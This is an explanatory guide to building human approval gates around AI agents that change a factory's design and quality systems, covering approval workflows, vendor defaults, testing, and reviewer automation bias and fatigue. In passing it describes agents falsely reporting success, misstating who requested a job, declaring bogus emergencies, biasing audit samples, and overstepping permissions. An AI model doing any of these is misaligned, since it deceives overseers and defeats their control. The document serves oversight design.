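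*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. Only 167 (2.78%) had a detectable human decision between the model and an outside action, such as sending an email or updating a database. In 68.32%, the model's output could reach an outside action without such a decision.

The other two-thirds of the workflows aren't necessarily unsafe, since many of their actions may be harmless. Public templates may also differ from what companies run privately, and Tang and colleagues studied the diagrams, not what happened when the workflows ran. But the 167 may be less protected than the count suggests, because a workflow qualified if any one of its routes included a person. A plant that starts from a public template should assume that it has to build the approval gate itself.

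### The seal change, step by step

For the valve plant, the action to control is a temporary change in the PLM that gives 48 valves their own part number and permits EPDM seals in them. Releasing those valves in the QMS is a separate action with its own approval. The change could go through these states:

```
PROPOSED    the agent saves the change as a draft in the PLM
            proposers = the agent + everyone who set its goal

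FROZEN      evidence = drawing, seal data, customer's reply, serial numbers
            code = hash(change, evidence, approval rules)

IN REVIEW   for role in [design engineer, quality manager]:
                approver = a qualified person who holds that role
                stop if approver is a proposer or reports to one
                save approver's answer with code
                if the answer is "refuse": go to REFUSED

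APPROVED    stop unless two different people approved the same code

RECHECKED   stop if either approval is withdrawn, out of date or used
            stop if the drawing, seal batch or customer's fluids differ

EXECUTED    mark both approvals as used
            the adapter writes the change to the PLM

CONFIRMED   read the change back from the PLM
            if it differs from the approved one: hold the valves, alert both
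```

The sales coordinator asked the agent for the Friday delivery, so the software does not let the coordinator approve the change. This works only if the software has a record of who gave the agent its goal. The plant should take that name from the login that started the job, because an agent could fill in a "requested by" field incorrectly.

The agent first proposed EPDM seals for all 60 valves, and the design engineer reduced the number to 48. That edit produces a new version with a new code, which both the engineer and the quality manager have to approve. Without this rule, the engineer could approve the version for 48 valves while the quality manager was still looking at the version for 60. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes the same safeguard for a payment file that needs two approvers. The software issues permission to pay only once both approvals refer to the same code.

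An approver may narrow a proposal in this way and remain independent. But if the engineer replaces EPDM with a third rubber, that is a new proposal, and a second engineer should decide on it.

Two engineers could not replace the design engineer and the quality manager, who check different facts, even though the software would count two approvals.

### Checking again before acting

Suppose both people approve the change at noon, and at 2 pm the customer writes that the cooling line gets an oily flush every summer. The approvals are genuine and the code still matches, but the reason for approving the seals no longer holds. A guarded commit would not catch this by itself, because its four conditions cover the workflow, the rules, the content and any reused decision, but not outside events since the approval.

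*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) also says that an approval "can be authentic yet stale", and recommends another check immediately before a consequential step, such as sending a design for fabrication.

The approvers should list the facts their decision depends on, because the software cannot infer them. For the seals, these are the customer's fluids, the seal batch, the drawing revision and the 48 serial numbers. The check will still miss a change that nobody entered, so if the customer mentions the flush to the sales coordinator by phone, the coordinator has to record it.

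The adapter also has to prevent the same approval from being used twice. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), each approval allows one execution. The software marks the approval as used before it starts anything it cannot undo, so a second attempt cannot use it again. A change in value, revision or state also cancels the approval.

If the network fails just after the adapter sends a change, the adapter can't determine whether the PLM received it. Retrying could create a second part number, but giving up could leave the part without one. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach the same identifying code to every attempt so that the receiving system can detect repeats. If the plant's PLM doesn't support this, the adapter should check the current entry before retrying.

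The last step is to read the official entry, because a success message shows only that the PLM accepted something. For an important change, a person can also compare the entry with the approved version. *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, a NIST control reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires two qualified people to approve and implement selected changes. Both need the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved.

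### Edits, silence and emergencies

The sequence needs a planned outcome for every way it can be interrupted.

| Event | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits the change after an approval | Cancels both approvals and asks for new ones |
| An approver refuses | Closes the request and keeps the reason |
| Nobody answers by the deadline | Leaves the PLM unchanged and asks a named deputy |
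| The deputy does not answer either | Closes the request and tells the proposer |
| An approval expires before the adapter acts | Asks the approver to look at the current evidence |
| Somebody withdraws an approval | Stops the change, or alerts both approvers if it is already in the PLM |
| Equipment is in a dangerous state | Allows actions from a short list agreed in advance, then opens a review |

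Cancelling approvals after every edit may seem excessive when somebody has only corrected a spelling mistake. But someone or something would have to decide which edits are harmless, and a single digit in a serial number can look as minor as a typing error. Software teams already work with a similar rule. If programmers add new code after an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer, the approval lapses just as a person's does, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). (A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code.)

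After a refusal, the coordinator may have good reason to ask again, for example if the customer confirms that all 60 valves are for water. The new request should show the approver the earlier refusal and what has changed since. Otherwise the coordinator could keep sending the same request until a different engineer is on duty.

Silence should never count as approval of a release or a design change. One template in the study by Tang and colleagues has separate branches for approved, rejected and timed-out requests, and sends the timed-out ones to a manager. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a defined time for review and a way to reach someone else when the usual reviewer is unavailable.

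Escalation can remove the independence that the approval gate is meant to provide. If requests go to the production manager whenever the quality manager is away, such as on weekends, the person responsible for output will decide on quality. A deputy must have the same qualifications as the usual approver and pass the same eligibility check. If the only deputy is a proposer, the request has to wait for an eligible approver.

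For emergencies, the plant could give shift supervisors a separate login that can only stop a machine, lower its pressure or place a lot on hold. The software would record each use and open a review for somebody who was not involved. An agent should not be able to declare an emergency, because it could then treat a late order as one.

### Using an earlier decision again

Reusing decisions saves work when the same request recurs. Suppose the quality manager approves a change to one customer's packing instructions, and the customer orders the same valve with the same packing a month later. Bindschaedler and colleagues would allow the software to reuse the approval if the rules have not changed, the two requests match and the manager's authority is still valid. The software then writes a new record that points to the original decision. A reused approval cannot be the source for another, so an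 auditor never has to follow a long chain back to a person.

The difficult part is deciding what has to match. In the researchers' tests on writing suggestions, exact matches could have replaced 72% of reviews, but in about 38% of those cases the earlier decision differed from the one the writer made. People may accept a sentence one day and reject it the next, so the mismatch rate may be lower for a factory's decisions. Two requests can also match on paper when the facts that matter differ. The valve plant's orders list a size and a pressure but no fluid, so an order for an oil line could match one for a cooling-water line.

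### Electronic signatures

For drugs, medical devices and other FDA-regulated products, many electronic approvals also have to meet 21 CFR Part 11, the US rule on electronic records and signatures. eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The meaning is useful when an agent has gathered the evidence, because a quality manager who signs for "review" has not necessarily approved anything. Software that treats every signature as an approval could count that review as one.

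Under section 11.70 of the rule (FDA, 2024), a signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can copy the signature to another record by ordinary means. Storing the approval with a hash of the change is one way to create that link. The rule also requires an audit trail that keeps earlier entries visible, as well as checks to ensure that only authorised people can sign. Where appropriate, it also requires checks that steps happen in the permitted order.

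Each signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may use it. An agent that signs with the quality manager's stored password would therefore break this rule, even if the manager had agreed. Signatures that don't use biometrics like fingerprints need at least two components, such as a user name and password. In one continuous session, the manager must enter both components for the first signature but only one for each later signature, so signing 40 records in a row can be quick.

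A Part 11 signature shows who signed what, but the rule does not require the signer to be someone other than the proposer, so a valid signature can still be self-approval. The valve plant does not have to follow Part 11, but it could sensibly require the signer's name, the time of signing, the signature's meaning and a link to the signed record for its own approvals, and add the eligibility check.

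### What OpenAI's and NVIDIA's defaults secure

Many plants will buy their agents instead of building them, so the default settings matter. In OpenAI's workspace agents, which companies can build and share in ChatGPT, actions that change a connected app default to "Always ask" during a run. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that this setting can be changed to "Never ask" or to a custom rule for particular actions in some apps. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), the person who builds an agent can configure its approvals, while administrators control which apps and actions are available.

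Under this default, the agent pauses until a person confirms, but OpenAI's documents contain no rule that this person must be different from the one who started the run. The sales coordinator could therefore ask for a new delivery date and then approve it. OpenAI advises administrators to define their own expectations for review and approval before widely introducing agents that can change other systems.

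The agent's login also matters. An agent can use the account of whoever runs it, or one shared account. If the quality manager builds an agent and connects it with their own login, other users may be able to act with the manager's rights. OpenAI warns about this risk and recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs. In the valve plant, that account should not be able to release lots.

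NVIDIA's design for managed workspaces is stricter. Agents normally read, draft and propose, and NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* lists human review before any write to a system of record as a basic control. The agent works in its own area and submits its changes for review, so the reviewer can decide hours later. A proxy handles passwords so the agent never sees them, which is close to the separation that guarded commits need.

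NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes a signed record for each job that lists the task, tools, duration and approval mode, which can be autonomous or require human review of writes. The agent's sponsor, the person on whose behalf it works, can revoke this record. NVIDIA holds the reviewer accountable for the action, but its design does not state that the reviewer must be someone other than the sponsor. A plant could add the names of eligible approvers to the record, as long as the sponsor cannot edit them.

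GitHub's product enforces part of this separation. Where a repository requires approvals, the person who asked the Copilot agent for a change cannot supply one of them, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that another reviewer must approve it. Since September 2026, however, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code review count as a required approval, in place of a second person's. This setting is off by default.

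| Product | Default before an agent's change takes effect | Does it exclude the requester as approver? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workspace agents | The agent asks for approval during the run | No rule in the documents |
| NVIDIA managed workspaces | A person reviews writes to systems of record | No rule in the documents |
| GitHub Copilot, where approvals are compulsory | A reviewer approves the code | Yes, but administrators can let an AI reviewer count |

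A plant can use any of these products for quality releases or design changes if it puts the eligibility check in its own adapter. A low-risk action, such as sending a reminder to a technician, doesn't need even a simple confirmation.

### Tests before going live

The plant should test the complete workflow on a copy of its systems, with invented lots and orders. After each test, someone should check the PLM, QMS, ERP or CMMS directly, because the agent may report success when nothing has changed.

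| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Refuse the seal change | The PLM stays the same, even after a restart |
| Approve it | The PLM contains the change exactly once |
| Approve one change and refuse another in the same plan | Only the approved change takes effect |
| Approve two changes in the same reply | Both take effect |
| Restart the server between approval and execution | The approved change still finishes |
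| Add a 49th valve after approval | The adapter blocks the change |
| Replace the customer's "water" with "oil" after approval | The adapter blocks the change |
| Withdraw an approval just before execution | The adapter blocks the change |
| Let the approval expire, or never answer | The PLM stays the same |
| Send an old approval again | The adapter blocks the second attempt |
| Have the coordinator approve, then try through a second account or as a deputy | The software rejects all three attempts |
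| Tell the agent to change the PLM directly | The PLM denies access |
| Cut the network just after the adapter sends the change | The PLM contains the change once, or an alert asks a person to check |

Someone other than the person who built the workflow should help choose the tests, since the builder will probably think of the failures they have already prevented. A quality engineer could add cases from the plant's history, such as a split lot or a supplier's late correction.

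How often to repeat a test depends on what it is testing. Google's toolkit lost one of two combined approvals in all three tasks, so a few runs under the right conditions would have exposed the fault. A language model may fail only occasionally, so the plant should repeat tests that depend on the model's behaviour many more times. It should leave the most important refusals to the adapter, which does not rely on the model to obey them.

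The researchers found the CrewAI fault in one version, and a later update could fix it or introduce another. The plant should run the whole set of tests again whenever it changes the model, the toolkit, the adapter or the approval rules, and keep the agent in draft-only mode until they all pass.

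## Whether the approver can judge the proposal

An approval gate can verify that the right person approved a particular change under the current rules, but not that the person understood it. Suppose the design engineer and the quality manager had each read the agent's summary for ten seconds and approved EPDM seals for all 60 valves. Their approvals would have passed every check in the software, and 12 valves with the wrong seals could have ended up in an oil line.

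Those would have been formal approvals, meaning valid decisions by people with the authority to make them. For an informed approval, the approver must also have examined evidence that could have changed the decision. That depends on five conditions:

- Competence. The approver can recognise a bad proposal, for example because they know that EPDM swells in mineral oil.
- Time. The approver can read the drawing and the seal maker's data before the deadline.
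- Evidence that the agent did not select alone. In the rush order, the decisive fact came from the customer and was in none of the plant's systems.
- Freedom to refuse. A refusal takes no more effort than an approval and does not count against the approver.
- Feedback. The approver finds out which past decisions were wrong. An engineer who never hears about returned valves can repeat a mistake for years.

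### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a plant's situation, which took place in a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021. Workers judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. An AI gave each board a quality score. One group saw only the score, and the other also saw a heatmap highlighting where the AI had detected a possible defect.

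The AI alone would have caught 26 of the 28 defective boards. Workers with only the score caught about 23 on average, and those with the heatmap caught about 26. When the AI was wrong, the score-only group overruled it 86.4% of the time and the heatmap group 96.9%. The score-only group did worse than the AI mainly because each worker also overruled about 13 correct scores on average. These workers could overrule the AI, but the score gave them little help in deciding when to do so.

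The 48 workers included in the results had almost 14 years' experience on average and knew the products. The researchers excluded two others who had approved every board and six who ran out of time, but a plant can't exclude such workers from its own shift. Heatmaps don't always help people catch the AI's mistakes. In a parallel test with chest X-rays, radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those without overruled 57.7%.

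Some errors are much harder for reviewers to catch than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. In the valve plant, a mistyped serial number is like a wrong digit, but an approver needs technical knowledge to judge the choice of rubber.

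Other results vary widely. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's wrong answers to hard questions usually adopted them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court judgments caught most of the wrong recommendations but accepted some. Expertise may explain part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. A plant can therefore expect a design engineer to judge seals better than a sales coordinator would.

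Even an expert may stop looking where the software marks nothing. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that scans cooker hoods on a live production line in Turkey and marks possible defects for an operator to verify. The defect detector was about 85% accurate. With the robot, operators looked at the product 82% less often and reported less mental demand, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Most of the detector's errors were false alarms, which the operator can correct. But an operator who looks mainly at the marks has little chance of finding an unmarked defect. None of the project's four targets was a count of unmarked defects.

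### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to pay less attention to each one, a tendency known as approval fatigue. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

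A 97% approval rate could be right if nearly all the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

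The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than a quality manager does. Anthropic also used the results to support a change to its own product. In its earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Users respond differently when Claude Code presents a whole plan instead of a single command, and they reject 39% of plans. Anthropic does not establish why. A plan may be easier to judge, or users may want the work done another way. The difference is still a reason for a plant to show each approver the complete rush order and ask for one decision, instead of sending a string of small requests.

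Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work without approving each step, but interrupt it more often. Relying on interruption could work for job sequences, which a planner can still change, but not for lots that have left the warehouse.

### Errors that rarely occur

When an agent rarely makes bad proposals, its reviewer can become more likely to miss them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

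Experts show the same pattern in their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. That session was also an obvious test, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

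Rare kinds of error are even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A quality manager who often sees missing readings may therefore notice the next one but overlook the first wrong rubber in three years.

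These percentages come from searches for objects in pictures. Reading a proposal is a different task, so a plant can't assume the same percentages will apply. It can still expect approvers' attention to fall when almost every proposal is sound, and it should measure how much.

### Two checks that are really one

A second approver does not help much if they only confirm what the first one said. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of the doses. Of those 3,563, the second nurse independently checked only 36 (1.0%). For another 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other.

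Among doses that nurses were required to double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between checking and fewer errors. Too few of the checks were independent to show whether independent checks would have worked better. When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The nurses may have chosen well when to check, or the more careful nurses may have checked more often.

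In an independent check, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes it, the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. In the valve plant, the quality manager should likewise compare the seal batch with the approved change before reading the agent's conclusion or hearing the engineer's. A message reading "Engineering is happy, just need your click" primes the manager to agree by giving the engineer's conclusion first.

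### Three hundred proposals in one shift

The valve plant's agent makes 300 proposals a day. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 600 minutes, but a shift has only 480. To finish within a shift, a reviewer would have to spend no more than 96 seconds on each proposal and take no breaks. By comparison, the medicine double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed took 6.4 minutes each.

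If standing limits cover 240 of the proposals, the reviewer can spend six minutes on each of the other 60. That takes six hours and leaves two hours for questions, samples and rest.

Suppose 2% of the 300 proposals, or six, are wrong, and the reviewer sees all six. On average, a reviewer who misses 10% of errors will approve 0.6 of them, and one who misses 50% will approve three. But some of the errors may fall within the standing limits, where nobody reviews them.

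| Where the six errors are | Errors that pass at a 10% miss rate | Errors that pass at a 50% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 60 reviewed proposals | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Spread evenly over all 300 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| All within the standing limits | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If the errors are spread evenly, reviewing 60 proposals carefully lets through more errors than reading all 300 in a hurry and missing half the errors. With these figures, the careful review lets through fewer only if fewer than about 2.7 of the six errors fall within the limits.

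This count treats all errors as equal, but those within well-chosen standing limits should be cheap ones, such as a box of wrong gaskets.

The plant still needs to check whether the limits hide errors. Suppose 2% of the 240 proposals are wrong, and the reviewer spends one of the spare hours checking ten chosen at random. If the reviewer misses 10% of errors, the checks will find about one a week. The reviewer should choose the sample with a random number generator rather than let the agent choose it, because the agent might leave out the cases that matter.

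Good sorting may also make the reviewer more alert. If all six errors are among the 60 proposals, one in ten is wrong instead of one in 50, and people tend to find a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

### Designing a better review

Approvers can record their own judgement before they see the agent's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people in Spain judge criminal cases with advice from a fictitious AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement. The participants were not legal professionals, and each judged only a few cases.

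For a quality release, the QMS could show the manager the test readings, the drawing and any open deviations. The manager would decide whether to release or hold before seeing the agent's recommendation, and would have to explain any later change of mind. This takes longer, so it suits releases and design changes better than routine orders. Anthropic applies a similar idea to its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's arguments for them. In the company's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made the classifier worse at spotting overreach.

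**Raw data and contrary evidence.** The heatmaps in the Siemens factory helped because workers could compare the marked area with what they knew about the board. For a seal change, the equivalent is a link to the exact line of the drawing and to the seal maker's data. The approver should also see the best reasons to refuse, which a separate reviewing agent could collect. Senoner and colleagues did not test whether contrary evidence helps, so the plant would have to test this itself. The plant can also display the agent's recent error rate, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

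Many approval forms require a reason only for a refusal, which makes approval the easier choice. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. A plant should require about as much effort to approve as to refuse. To approve a seal, for example, the engineer could have to enter the customer's fluid and the source of that information, because a box that accepts "OK" would add little more than a click.

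**Planted errors.** Airports project false images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to test their screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea with students searching for letters. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, people got no better at finding a kind of target that the researchers never planted. A factory that tests its reviewers only with planted missing readings should therefore not expect them to get better at noticing wrong materials.

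The evidence for planting is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of common targets improved detection but increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having two people screen the images. Planting is still useful for measuring how well reviewers judge proposals, because the right answer is already known. The adapter must block every planted proposal, even if the reviewer approves it, and the reviewer should learn the result immediately.

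**Rotation and delay.** Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, which suggests that shorter turns might help, although the company did not test rotation. Rotation also makes collusion harder, but it is useful only if every reviewer is competent. A forced delay is less promising, because Becker and colleagues list it among the remedies that failed to solve the problem of rare targets. A plant should therefore not rely on disabling the "Approve" button for ten seconds.

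**Selective checks.** Reviewing fewer items may work better than reviewing everything. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, found that double-checking the preparation of only high-risk drugs detected errors more effectively than double-checking all drugs. A survey can't show that the policy caused the difference, but the result supports concentrating reviewers' time on dangerous actions.

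### What a refusal rate can't show

Two reviewers can have the same refusal rate but catch different numbers of errors. Suppose each refuses six of 300 proposals, or 2%. The first refuses the six that are wrong, while the second picks six at random and will usually catch none of the errors.

People who rarely overrule an AI may be using it well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AIs, and 7.7% of their final answers differed from both. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three quarters for the better AI on each question. But people may also rarely overrule an AI that predicts poorly. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with a tool for predicting reoffending 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend.

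A high refusal rate proves little either. Workers in the Siemens experiment who saw only a score often refused when the AI was right. To interpret the rate, a plant also needs to know:

- how many planted errors each reviewer catches
- how many refusals turn out to be justified
- how many errors random samples find among approved proposals
- which later defects and complaints trace back to an approval

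Early miss rates will be imprecise because they rest on few planted errors. If a reviewer misses three of 30, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Defects that appear later take even longer to count. For example, a valve may leak only after months in service. Managers should use early results to improve the review, not to rank reviewers. If they punish every miss, reviewers may reject sound work to protect themselves.

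### The reviewer who takes the blame

A weak reviewer can delay the work, catch almost nothing and then take the blame for the machine's mistake. This is a serious objection to human approval, and much of the evidence supports it. In the children's hospital, compulsory double-checks had no measurable benefit, and double-checking took 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". The interviews suggested that the policy served the organisation's need for control more than the nurses' own concerns.

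The objection is a good reason to end a review that doesn't work, but someone should still answer for the decision. If a production director gives a quality manager 300 proposals to check in a shift, the director should answer for errors the manager had no realistic chance of catching. The manager should still answer for ignoring an expired calibration clearly visible on the screen.

To make this division fair, the software can record what evidence the approver saw, how long they had and how many other requests they handled that day. Approvers should also be able to send a request back because they lack time or evidence. The software should treat a returned request as refused until somebody fixes the problem, and managers should not count the return against the approver.

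### When to improve, automate or stop

Before choosing between the agent alone, the reviewer alone and the two together, the plant should compare all three on the same cases, including serious errors new to both the agent and the reviewer.

| What the plant finds | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch many more errors with more time or better evidence | Improve the review | Seal substitutions |
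| A fixed rule catches errors at least as well as a good reviewer, and those it misses do little harm | Automate the decision under that rule | Gasket orders |
| Reviewers still miss serious errors under good conditions, or checking takes as long as doing the work | Stop using the agent for this decision | Explanations of why a valve leaked |

A validated rule is one the plant has tested on cases that its designers did not use when writing it. For gasket orders, the purchasing manager's standing limit could serve as the rule if it passes such a test and someone keeps checking a sample of the orders. If a law or contract reserves a decision for a person, that person still makes it.

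For the leaking valve, the agent might blame a scratched seal and cite three similar cases. If the quality manager can check that explanation only by taking the valve apart and repeating the investigation, it saves no time and may steer the manager towards the wrong cause. The agent can still collect the readings and the valve's history, but it should stop there and leave the explanation to the person who opens the valve.
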